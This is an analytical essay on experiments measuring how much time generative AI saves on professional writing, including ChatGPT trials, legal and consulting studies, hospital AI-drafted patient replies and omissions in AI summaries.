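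Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a trial in which law students with GPT-4 finished four drafting tasks 22% faster on average. The tasks were a complaint, a contract, a memo to a client and part of an employee handbook. Because the 22% is an average, the gap between these tasks could be as wide as Trane's.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a trial better suited to comparing tasks. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students each did six tasks, including an email to a client, a contract and a legal memo. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent, a tool that draws on a library of legal sources. The researchers randomly assigned which tasks each student did with each tool and which without AI. The tools raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks. This suggests that gains had spread to most kinds of legal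 writing by then, although higher productivity can reflect better work as well as faster work.

The University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised study of about 100 students who combined legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Students who used AI to combine the sources finished that step sooner, and their work on it was 50% to 70% better. Like the Trane summary, this step consisted of condensing material the students already had.

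*A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI* (Marsal and Perkowski, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave employees at the National Bank of Slovakia access to AI for a range of workplace tasks. Access improved both quality and efficiency for most participants, but it helped more with non-routine tasks than routine ones. The differences were large enough that, in a simulation, the bank could raise its output by 7.3% by reassigning tasks among its AI-equipped staff.

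## How much time does AI save on longer professional writing?

Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment with ChatGPT found a time saving of 40%, the most cited figure for professional writing. Their tasks took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with two to four minutes for Trane's. Trials with legal documents, consulting work and short stories have found smaller savings, even with newer models.

### Noy and Zhang's experiment

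Noy and Zhang, then doctoral students in economics at MIT, ran the experiment within three months of ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot used GPT-3.5. Trane's assistant also used GPT-3.5 a year later. They used Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to recruit marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals and managers. About two thirds of the participants had never used ChatGPT.

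Every participant did the two writing tasks for their occupation, in random order. The tasks included press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. Winn (2023), in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, gives as examples a cover letter for a grant application, an email about a company reorganisation, and a plan for using customer data to decide who should receive push notifications.

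Participants earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $14 that depended on their grades. Three professionals from the same occupation graded each text from 1 to 7, without knowing who had used AI. Graders earned more if their grades agreed with the others', but agreement was only moderate, with a correlation of 0.44 between two graders of the same text.

Everyone did the first task without AI. The AI group then registered for ChatGPT, received some guidance and learned they could use it on the second task. The control group registered for Overleaf, an online editor for scientific documents, and fewer than 5% used it.

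Noy and Zhang measured each person's change from the first task to the second, so a slow writer who went from 40 minutes to 29 counts as 11 minutes faster, even if most of the control group finished sooner. The first task also showed who wrote well before anyone had ChatGPT.

The survey saved each participant's text every minute. Noy and Zhang used these snapshots to check the times participants reported and to look for large blocks of text that appeared all at once, a likely sign of pasting from ChatGPT.

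More people dropped out of the AI group (11%) than the control group (6%), perhaps partly because technical problems kept about 8% of the AI group from registering for ChatGPT. If slow writers were the most likely to drop out, the higher dropout in the AI group would exaggerate the time saved. Noy and Zhang report that their findings hold even under extreme assumptions about who dropped out.

### A saving of 11 minutes

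On the second task, the control group averaged 27 minutes and the AI group 17, a difference of 10 minutes, or 37%. Noy and Zhang also compared each person's change from the first task, adjusting for occupation and task order, and estimated a difference of 11 minutes, which they report as 40%.

Participants reported these times themselves, but the snapshots gave very similar results. The whole distribution of times shifted towards faster work, so a few very slow people can't explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.55 to 0.95 standard deviations, or roughly 8 to 14 minutes, which is about 30% to 52% of the control group's average time.

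The 11-minute saving is the effect of access to ChatGPT. Access raised usage by only 60 to 70 percentage points, so people who used ChatGPT because they were offered it probably saved more, about 16 to 18 minutes.

The AI group also received higher grades, averaging 4.5 compared with 3.8 for the control group, a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations.

When people choose how long to work, they can use a better tool to finish sooner, write something better, or both. To isolate the effect on quality, Noy and Zhang required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so any benefit from ChatGPT should appear in the grades. According to the plan they filed with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, anyone who didn't work for the full 15 minutes would lose the bonus. The AI group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but with only about 90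 people in this part of the trial, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The main results exclude these people, so the 40% figure is based on about 360 participants rather than 453. Noy and Zhang had aimed to recruit 600.

The Trane paper's figure of 54% doesn't match either version of Noy and Zhang's study. Freeman and colleagues describe a sample of 444 people, as in the draft Noy and Zhang released in March 2023, but that draft reported a saving of 37%. Freeman and colleagues also cite a 27% improvement in grades, while the published article reports 18%.

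### How people used ChatGPT

Most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with few changes or none. In the published article, 33% of the AI group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and 53% reported editing it first. These add up to 86%, but only 80% of the group used ChatGPT, so the percentages probably refer to users only. In the March draft, the unedited share was 68%.

Participants who edited after pasting in a large block of text stayed active for an average of 3.3 minutes, though most stopped within two. They typically replaced a placeholder or rearranged a sentence. Those who stayed active longer didn't get better grades, and the AI group's texts scored no higher than answers taken straight from ChatGPT. Freeman and colleagues, however, report that human input added value to the responses.

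*A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed another ChatGPT experiment and found something similar. Among people who used the chatbot, those who spent longer on the task didn't produce more creative answers (correlation −0.08), though with roughly 90 people, the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from the extra time.

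The AI group's 17 minutes seems long if editing took so little time. Part of the reason is that a fifth of the group didn't use ChatGPT. If those people took 27 minutes, like the control group, the ChatGPT users averaged about 14 or 15. That would leave about 11 minutes for reading the assignment, writing prompts and anything else they did before pasting.

Participants' accounts suggest a different breakdown. In the March draft, people without AI reported spending about 25% of their time brainstorming, 50% writing a rough draft and 25% editing. With ChatGPT, the drafting share fell by more than half and the editing share more than doubled. Applied to the average times, these shares imply that editing rose from about 7 minutes to more than 8, while drafting fell from about 13 minutes to 4 or less. The drop in drafting time accounts for nearly the whole saving.

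Eight minutes of editing is far more than the 3.3 minutes in the snapshots. The snapshots recorded changes to the text, so they may have missed time that people spent reading ChatGPT's answer or asking it for another version. People may also have misjudged how they divided their time.

### Weaker and stronger writers

ChatGPT saved weaker and stronger writers about 10 minutes each, but narrowed the gap in quality between them. Writers with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points, while those with high grades kept theirs. In the control group, participants who scored one point higher on the first task scored 0.41 points higher on the second. In the AI group, the difference was only 0.14 points.

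This doesn't necessarily mean that the weaker writers learned to write better. If two people submit nearly the same ChatGPT answer, they will get similar grades regardless of their ability. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and interpret it as a sign of automation rather than learning.

Noy and Zhang also tested whether ChatGPT particularly helps people who have good ideas but struggle to write them down. They asked participants to rank their own skills in communication, problem solving and creativity. Those who ranked communication last didn't improve their grades more than the others.

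In Merali's 2024 trial with translators, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model saved the slower half about 90 seconds and the faster half about 21. Merali divided the translators by how long they took on a first task without AI, whereas Noy and Zhang divided their participants by grades. People who start out slow have more time to save.

Merali reports these savings as 21.1% for the slower half of the translators and 4.9% for the faster half, but both percentages appear to be relative to the average time of all the translators. The slower half took more than twice as long as the faster half, so measuring each saving against the group's own time narrows the gap. Calculated that way from the published regression, the savings are roughly 14% and 9%.

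### One average for many kinds of writing

Noy and Zhang's 40% time saving combines press releases, reports, analysis plans and emails, and their article includes no separate figure for each. The savings on individual tasks could therefore differ as widely as Trane's, which were 3% on the email and 69% on the summary. Those two average 36%, close to Noy and Zhang's 40%.

About 42% of the participants were managers, although the registered plan called for about 30%, so the average depends more on the two management tasks than on any others.

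Separate results for the smaller occupations would be very imprecise. Only about 10% of the participants were marketers, which leaves around 18 in each group after excluding people with a fixed 15 minutes. If their times varied as much as those on the first task, the estimate of the marketers' saving would be uncertain by about 9 minutes in either direction, so a true saving of 11 minutes would be hard to distinguish from one of 2 or 20.

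The average is also weak evidence about short messages. The emails in this trial were delicate and took 20 minutes or more, so AI could save a lot of time on them but almost none on a three-minute request to a supervisor.

All the tasks suited ChatGPT in some respects. Noy and Zhang note that the tasks called for clear, fairly generic writing and that participants could describe them in a short prompt. The tasks didn't require knowledge of a particular company or precise facts, partly because the researchers couldn't afford to have every claim checked. Noy told Winn that AI may save less time in real work, where people "need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts".

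Participants' later experience supports this to some extent. Two weeks after the trial, 34% of the former AI group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. About a third of those who weren't using it said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their customers or products.

### Legal and consulting work

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a trial in which law students saved 22% of their time with GPT-4, about half the saving Noy and Zhang found. Legal documents depend more on accuracy and the details of a case than the writing Noy and Zhang tested.

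Freeman and colleagues cite a Harvard Business School study that found a similar result for management consultants. The 758 consultants worked on marketing, branding and product management tasks. With GPT-4, they completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

*AI-Powered Lawyering*, the later trial with law students, found productivity gains of 34% to 140% with the reasoning model o1-preview and 38% to 115% with the legal research tool Vincent, depending on the task. These figures come from Best of AI, a website that summarises AI news. If the gains came entirely from faster work, they would equal time savings of 25% to 58% with o1-preview and 28% to 53% with Vincent. But o1-preview also improved quality by 10% to 28%, so its time savings were smaller if the productivity measure includes quality.

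Newer models improve on earlier ones more clearly in quality than in speed. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that earlier research had already shown that AI speeds up legal work, and that the new finding was that it consistently made the work better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* contrasts this with the results for older models such as GPT-4. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports a similar trend in the later University of Minnesota trial, where recent tools produced better work than earlier models had.

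### Pay that depends on quality

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) suggest that how people are paid is one likely reason for the small time saving in their experiment. People paid only to finish a task may accept the first AI draft, while those paid for good work may spend some of the saved time improving it.

Jo and Raghavan asked 200 people to write a short story of 250 to 350 words. After up to five minutes of planning without AI, half could use OpenAI's GPT5-Mini while writing and the other half wrote alone. The AI group took 18.6 minutes on average, about 10% less than the control group's 20.6. Jo and Raghavan point out that people need time to read, judge and revise what the model writes.

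Everyone in the experiment could earn a bonus for the quality or originality of their story, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus reduced the time AI saved. Testing this would require another group without that bonus.

The time limits may also have reduced the saving. Participants had 20 minutes to write, plus up to five more if their story was too short or too long. The control group averaged 20.6 minutes, so many of its members must have reached the limit, which probably shortened their times more than the AI group's. Participants also had to wait at least five minutes before submitting a story, so they couldn't hand in an AI draft immediately.

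Noy and Zhang tested the effect of pay more directly by comparing two bonus schemes. Two fifths of participants earned $1 for each point of their grade. Another two fifths earned the same plus $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, which gave them a stronger reason to do excellent work. Access to ChatGPT saved about the same amount of time under both schemes.

Both pay schemes rewarded quality, though, so Noy and Zhang's trial can't show how much time people would have saved on a flat fee either. It does suggest that paying more for top grades doesn't make people with ChatGPT spend longer. One reason may be that longer editing didn't lead to better grades, so the extra time wouldn't have earned them much.

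Editing was more worthwhile for the half of the story writers who could earn a bonus for being more original than the others, because AI drafts tended to resemble one another. Many opened with someone waking up. These writers spent up to 50% more time on their prompts than those paid for technical quality, and copied less of the AI's text. Jo and Raghavan found that much of the added variety appeared to come from people's own edits. A bonus is therefore most likely to reduce the time saved when it rewards something the AI's first draft lacks and the writer can add.

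### Do stronger models save more time?

The time saved was smaller in the trials with newer models: 40% with GPT-3.5, 22% with GPT-4 on legal documents and 10% with GPT5-Mini on short stories. But the tasks, participants and time limits also differed, so the age of the model may not explain the decline. Merali's two trials offer a better comparison because each randomly assigned people different models for the same kinds of task.

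| | Translation (2024) | Consulting, data analysis and management (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | More than 500 |
| Average time without AI | 10 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Change in time for a model trained with ten times the computing power | −12.3% | About −6% |
| p-value | 0.001 | About 0.31 |

The evidence is strong for translation. With all 13 models combined, Merali found that AI cut the average time from 601 to 414 seconds, or 31%, and that people worked faster with models trained with more computing power. Merali estimates that if Noy and Zhang had repeated their trial with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the translation study, the saving would have been about 55% instead of 40%. This estimate assumes that better models speed up other kinds of writing in the same proportion as translation.

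The second trial is closer to Noy and Zhang's because its tasks included revising a business report and evaluating contracts. The effect of computing power was smaller in this trial and could easily be due to chance. The trial's main result, an 8% fall in task time for each year of model progress, is statistically significant, but it doesn't depend only on differences between models.

To calculate the yearly trend, Merali dated each model by the number of months from November 2022 to its release, and assigned zero months to people without AI. If every model saved exactly 30% of the time, the people at month zero would still be slower than everyone else, and a line fitted through all the results would slope downwards. Part of the 8% could therefore come from having any AI at all, so extrapolations based on it, including the one for Trane's tasks, may be too high.

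The time fell by 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, but by 4.8% a year for tasks that involved other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The smaller decline was not significantly different from zero. The participants had a text-only chatbot with limited access to tools, so these results may underestimate the time that systems able to operate other software would save.

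Merali also reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, but the average AI user doesn't seem to have been faster. The average time was about 26 minutes for all participants and about 25 for those without AI. Because each completed task paid a fixed amount, the earnings figure alone would suggest a time saving of about 45%.

Both results can be true if AI made some people very fast while others took longer. If one person spends 5 minutes on a $15 task and another spends 45, their average time is 25 minutes and their average pay is $1.67 per minute. If both spend 25 minutes, the average time is the same, but they earn only 60 cents per minute.

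People may also have kept working on drafts that were already good enough. On the analysis and writing tasks, the strongest models scored between 5 and 6 out of 7 on their own, while people using them averaged about 4.3. Many of these people could have finished sooner and scored higher by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

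## Why does AI save so little time on email?

Instead of typing the email, someone using AI writes a prompt, waits, then checks and fixes the draft. A short email takes little time to type, so these steps can use up most of the time saved. At Trane, the median time was 204 seconds with AI and 211 without. The email was the first task there, so the AI group may also have lost time opening the assistant. Tools built into the mail program remove several of these steps, but hospitals that tried them for replies to patients still found little or no saving.

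### The steps in each method

Freeman and colleagues divide each task into steps. Someone writing by hand reads the task, types a response and sometimes edits it:

time by hand = reading the task + typing + editing

Someone using the assistant reads the same task, switches to another window and makes one or more attempts to get a good answer. Each attempt involves writing a prompt, waiting for the answer and reviewing it. The person then switches back and pastes the text into the survey:

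time with AI = reading the task + switching windows + attempts × (prompting + waiting + checking) + copying and pasting

The second formula has no step for correcting the pasted text by hand, which many people do. Adding that step, and leaving out the reading of the task because both methods require it, gives a break-even condition. AI saves time only if

switching + attempts × (prompting + waiting + checking) + copying and pasting + fixing < typing + editing

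This condition follows from Freeman and colleagues' formulas, though they don't state it. They argue instead that writing by hand is less complicated because it has fewer steps. But several quick steps can take less time than one slow one, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine which method is faster.

They also treat switching, copying and pasting as negligible. That would be reasonable for a 25-minute report, but the two medians for the email differ by only 7 seconds, so even 10 seconds of switching would matter. The survey recorded only the total time on each page, so the trial can't show how the AI group spent its 204 seconds.

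### An illustration with numbers

Two studies of doctors give rough speeds for composing and checking short messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), doctors at a Dutch hospital who started from a blank reply typically wrote 34 words in 88 seconds, or about 23 words per minute. The Trane control group wrote at the same speed, with 81 words in 211 seconds. Both figures include time spent thinking, so they are well below the speed of someone copying a text.

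Checking a draft is about seven times as fast as writing one. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed eye doctors reviewing AI answers to patients' questions. Their averages imply that a doctor who left an answer unchanged spent about 21 seconds on roughly 60 words, or 170 words per minute. The Dutch figures imply nearly the same speed, since doctors who kept much of a 53-word draft took 19 seconds longer to start their reply than those who began with a blank one.

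The table applies these speeds to the Trane email as an illustration. The 20-word prompt, the 10 seconds of waiting and the 10 seconds of switching and pasting are assumptions.

| Step | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 23-word task | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Switch windows, copy and paste | – | 10 seconds |
| Type the email (81 words) or the prompt (20 words) | 211 seconds | 52 seconds |
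| Wait for the answer | – | 10 seconds |
| Check the draft (355 words) | – | 125 seconds |
| **Total** | **219 seconds** | **205 seconds** |

Writing the prompt took up a quarter of the time participants spent on the task with AI, because the assistant had no information about why a particular employee wanted to attend the conference. Participants could type their reasons or paste in the task and accept made-up ones.

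The length of the draft matters even more. If the assistant had written 81 words instead of 355, checking would have taken 29 seconds and the whole task 109 seconds, half the time needed by hand. A second attempt, with another ten-word prompt, another wait and another full check, would add 161 seconds and make AI much slower than typing. Someone who pasted the draft without reading it would finish in 80 seconds.

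The totals are close to the medians at Trane, but other reasonable assumptions would change them by a minute or more. People in the trial also seem not to have checked their drafts this thoroughly. For the instructions, the AI group's median answer had 276 words, which would take 97 seconds to check at this speed, but the median time for the whole task was 72 seconds. Participants must have skimmed that answer or not read it at all.

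If checking took up most of the time on the email, people with longer drafts should have taken longer. The rank correlation between length and time was only 0.03 in the AI group, compared with 0.81 in the control group. With about 30 people, the trial could have missed a moderate relationship, but draft length probably isn't the whole explanation. Some participants may have taken more care over a message to their boss than over instructions for addressing a letter. The order of the tasks may also have mattered.

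### The email came first

Freeman and colleagues list the email as Task 1 and don't mention varying the order. If everyone started with the email, the AI group's time on it included finding and opening the assistant and perhaps logging in. The assistant was already open by the next task. The control group also had to get used to the survey but had no second program to open.

The times of the fastest participants fit this explanation. The fastest quarter of the AI group finished the email, which came first, within 83 seconds and each later task within 29 to 32 seconds. The control group had no similar drop after the first task. Its fastest quarter finished the email within 87 seconds and the later tasks within 128, 41 and 80 seconds.

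If opening the assistant took about 50 seconds, the median time for the email without that step would have been about 154 seconds, a saving of 27% instead of 3% and close to the 25% saving on the outline. To match the 69% saving on the summary, opening the assistant would have had to take about 139 seconds, which is implausible for people who already used it every week.

The email may also have needed more prompting than the later tasks, which would produce the same pattern in the times. Varying the task order or having everyone open the assistant before the clock started would have separated the two explanations. Noy and Zhang's participants registered for ChatGPT between their two tasks, so they had already set it up when they began the second.

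The Department for Business and Trade found a similarly small saving, even though its Copilot users began the email after another task and wrote it in Outlook, without opening a separate program. The saving can therefore be near zero even when no time is lost opening a tool. However, only five people took part, and the Copilot users may have known the material less well.

The order of the tasks therefore probably explains part of Trane's result, but there is no good way to tell how much. For a short email written with a 2024 tool, the evidence is consistent with a true time saving of anywhere from zero to about 25%. Cruces and colleagues found a saving within that range, 10% to 14%, with a newer model built into the survey page.

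The break-even condition also helps explain why other email experiments found larger time savings. In Haslberger and colleagues' trial, people improved an existing email, so they could paste most of the prompt. They saved 31% of their time. On a phone, where typing by hand is slow, AI drafts saved 37%.

### Drafts inside the mail program

Hospitals have tested built-in drafting on far more messages than any office trial has. Patients send questions through a website, and doctors answer them from an inbox in the hospital's medical records software. In several US hospitals and the Dutch one, this software used OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft a reply to each suitable message. The doctor could start with the draft or with a blank reply.

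This removes most of the extra steps in the Trane formula. The doctor doesn't switch windows, copy or paste, and the software assembles the prompt from the patient's message and parts of the medical record. There is usually no wait either. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, report that drafts typically appeared within a minute of a message's arrival, often long before a doctor would open it. The break-even condition becomes much simpler:

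checking + fixing < typing + editing

Even so, Tai-Seale and colleagues found no clear time saving at the University of California San Diego in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get access to the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also followed 70 colleagues who never had access. The software logged how long doctors read each message before starting a reply, and how long they then took to write and send it.

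Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8%. It reduced writing time by 5.9%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 16.6% reduction to a 6.2% increase. The study is therefore good evidence against a 20% cut in writing time, the effect size the researchers had planned for. Doctors spent about 6 seconds more on reading and perhaps 4 seconds less on writing. Their replies were also 17.9% longer.

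One of the published examples shows why a draft can fail to save time. A patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the 103-word draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence. The doctor's own 59-word reply explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. Although the software had access to the patient's record, it had no way to predict what the doctor would decide.

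A pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023 had a similar result. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the times of 162 clinicians in the five weeks before and after they received a tool that drafts replies to patients. The average time per reply was about 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it, a change that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who answered surveys both times rated their workload at 61 points out of 100 before the pilot and 47 after it. Drafts may make replying less tiring even when it takes just as long, but the pilot had no control group, so the workload may have fallen for some other reason.

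The Dutch study shows the trade-off most clearly, because it reports times separately by how much of the draft doctors kept.

| Type of reply | Median time before starting | Median time writing | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started blank | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Kept a substantial part of the draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Started with the draft but discarded nearly all of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

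A useful draft saved 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds of reading. (The medians for the steps don't add up to the median total.) An unsuitable draft made the whole reply about 14 seconds slower than starting from scratch, and 57% of the replies that began with a draft began with an unsuitable one. But doctors chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three rows may have differed in difficulty.

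### Drafts that nobody uses

Clinicians at Stanford used the AI draft for only 20% of their replies when one was available. If doctors in San Diego used drafts about as often, the drafts could have cut writing time by 30% on the replies where they were used and still reduced average writing time by only 6%.

Unused drafts also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined this problem at a New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted an answer to every message, but 80% of the messages received no reply. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts they were offered. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a difference of 24 seconds, or 7%.

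If the 19.4% refers to messages that received a reply, staff used about one draft in 26. Looking at each of the other 25 drafts for one second would cancel out the 24 seconds saved on that reply. The software could save much of this time by drafting only on request, but then the doctor would have to ask for the draft and wait.

A newer study points the same way. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reports that turnaround time rose after the tool was introduced, although clinicians replied faster when they used the drafts. Work outside normal hours didn't fall. The study used existing records, so the replies could have been faster because clinicians used drafts for the easiest messages. Turnaround time is also a poor measure of effort because it can include periods when nobody is working on a message.

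The evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies. Most used simulated or anonymised messages. In the trials with real inboxes, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used and didn't consistently save time.

### Editing a draft or asking for changes

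Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing the break-even condition directly. In 2025, they asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question went to three doctors. One wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and the third could change the draft only by typing instructions to the AI.

| Method | Average time | Share of drafts changed | Average time when the doctor made changes |
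|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52.0 seconds | – | – |
| Editing the draft | 27.9 seconds | 24% | 50.2 seconds |
| Instructing the AI | 46.4 seconds | 35% | 85.3 seconds |

Editing saved doctors 46% of their time on average, but nearly all of the saving came from drafts they sent unchanged. Answers they edited took about as long as writing new ones. Instructing the AI was slower still, because doctors needed an average of 2.6 instructions for each answer they changed and had to check the result every time.

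Based on these averages, and on the roughly 25 seconds taken by a draft that needed no instructions, instructing the AI saves time if fewer than about 45% of drafts need changes. Editing drafts directly would neither save nor lose much time if every draft needed changes. Both estimates assume that the extra drafts needing changes would take as long to correct as those in the experiment.

The doctors changed few drafts partly because the questions were general rather than about a particular patient's history. They also let some errors pass. One doctor would have recommended waiting two weeks before washing one's hair, but he left in the advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Some of the time saved therefore came from accepting advice that the doctors wouldn't have given on their own. Other doctors nevertheless rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and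 complete than those written from scratch.

### Newer models

The hospital trials mostly tested drafts from GPT-4, and drafts from newer models need less correction. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the tool built into the records software averaged 2.38. Drafts from systems the hospital ran itself, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimates that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%.

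Neither study timed anyone, but Sharma and colleagues found that sending a draft unchanged took doctors about 60% less time than writing an answer. If newer models raise the share of drafts that people can send as they are, the average saving on email could be much larger than in the trials from 2023 and 2024.

However good the model is, some corrections depend on information it doesn't have. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study of doctors' edits to AI drafts. Corrections to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, while scheduling corrections took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A tool with access to the clinic's calendar might avoid many scheduling errors, but a doctor would still have to supply or confirm the clinical judgement.

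### Writing email and reading it

The Trane task covered only writing, but handling work email also involves reading long threads and deciding which messages need an answer. AI can help with both by summarising, and the user needs to type in few facts because the text is already in the inbox.

In a one-week diary study by the Department for Business and Trade, staff with Copilot reported saving an average of 0.2 hours (about 12 minutes) each time they wrote an email and 0.6 hours (about 36 minutes) each time they summarised emails or other written communication.

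Summarising lost its advantage over writing emails when the department counted the time staff spent on outputs they didn't use and on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The saving on summaries fell to 0.2 hours (12 minutes), the same as the unchanged saving on emails. Staff apparently made some summaries only because Copilot made it easy. Twelve minutes per email is far more than the 13 seconds in the department's timed task, but people probably used Copilot for their longer or more difficult emails, and they may have overestimated the time saved.

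A worker can spend less total time on email without writing any faster, for example by reading summaries instead of full threads. Total time can also rise if colleagues use AI to send longer messages. At 170 words per minute, the AI group's median email would take about a minute and a half longer to read than the control group's.

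## Why does AI save more on summaries, instructions and outlines?

The AI group at Trane took about as long to produce a summary (a median of 77 seconds) as a set of instructions (72 seconds). The saving on the summary was larger because the control group needed 248 seconds for it and only 133 for the instructions. People who summarise by hand have to read the text before condensing it, and an assistant can do both. The instructions involved no reading, and the outline depended on facts that only the writer knew.

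### Summarising without reading

Someone who summarises an article with AI has to type almost nothing, because the article is most of the prompt. The Trane survey page showed the request and the 323-word article together, so participants could copy both into the assistant at once. For the email, they had to type their own reasons or accept ones the assistant made up.

The assistant also let people skip reading the article. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, the article takes 81 seconds to read, but the median participant in the AI group finished the whole task in 77 seconds.

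If participants spent 10 of those 77 seconds waiting and another 10 switching windows and pasting, they had about 57 left. Reading the median AI-group summary, which had 66 words, would take 17 of them. The remaining 40 seconds are enough to read about half the article, so many participants probably skimmed it or didn't read it at all.

A quarter of the AI group finished within 29 seconds, but the Trane article takes 48 seconds to read even at 400 words per minute. Veselovsky and colleagues treated that speed as implausibly fast when they looked for online workers who had secretly used AI. Some participants may have known enough to judge a summary without reading the article, since it was a general history of generative AI and many of them worked in data and analytics.

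Freeman and colleagues include the same reading time for both groups in their time budget. This is reasonable for the email, where everyone had to read a 23-word request. For the summary, though, the reading time includes the article, which only the control group had to read. An average reader would take 81 seconds to read it, about a third of the control group's median time and nearly half of the 171 seconds that AI saved.

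The rest of the saving came from writing. The median control participant read for 81 seconds and spent the remaining 167 seconds on a summary, which was typically 41 words long. That is about 15 words per minute, slower than the 23 for the email, probably because people went back to the article to decide what to include.

### The saving after a full check

If everyone in the AI group had spent another 81 seconds reading the article, their median time would have been 158 seconds and the saving would have been 36% instead of 69%. If they had read it at 170 words per minute, the speed at which doctors checked AI drafts, the saving would have been 23%. The 36% and 23% figures are probably a little low, because some people in the AI group had already read part of the article and some in the control group may have skimmed it.

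How much checking a summary needs depends on its use. Someone deciding whether to read an article can accept a few gaps, but a summary for a client needs more checking because the sender is responsible for any errors.

The Trane article shows why checking a summary requires reading the source. The article attributes a revival of the field in the early 2000s partly to a technique that researchers introduced in 2014. A summary could easily put the technique in the wrong decade, and a reader who hadn't seen the article might not notice. A summary could also leave out the article's closing concerns about misuse and still read smoothly.

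Missing information is especially hard to spot because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. A user can check a false statement by looking up one passage in the source. Finding an omission takes most of the work of writing a summary by hand, because the user has to go through the whole source, decide what matters and see whether the summary includes it.

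### Omissions and errors in AI summaries

Cambon and colleagues had people summarise a missed meeting in an email, and two raters checked each email for 15 details. Copilot users took about a quarter as long as the others but included fewer details, 11.06 on average compared with 12.40. Both groups had to write 200 to 300 words, so a difference in length probably doesn't explain the gap. But the groups came from different parts of Microsoft, and the tool dates from 2023.

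Some newer models leave out much less. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared three models on 114 meetings, including city council sessions and White House press briefings. The researchers work at Cisco, which sells a meeting product with AI summaries. For each meeting, they had a reference list of about 26 points and decisions that a summary should contain.

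| Average per meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference points missing from the summary | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Separate claims in the summary | 28 | 37 | 40 |
| Claims judged inaccurate | 12 | 16 | 18 |

GPT-5.1 left out the least but gave the user the most to check. The last row probably overstates the number of false claims. Two language models judged each claim against the reference list instead of the transcript, so they could mark a true detail as inaccurate if the list didn't contain it. The lists were also written mostly by language models, and people reviewed only 22 of them.

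A later model didn't necessarily do better. In Zhong and colleagues' test on the 56 council and company meetings, GPT-5.4 covered 88% of the reference points. GPT-5.1 had covered about 92% on nearly the same meetings.

Omissions are more common when the source is long and specialised. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays from a dataset of 5,000, in which the notes for each stay averaged about 580 sentences. For each stay reviewed, a program picked out up to ten sentences that seemed important but were missing from the summary. An average of 5.6 per stay were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician. The review covered only AI summaries, so it can't show whether doctors would have left out less.

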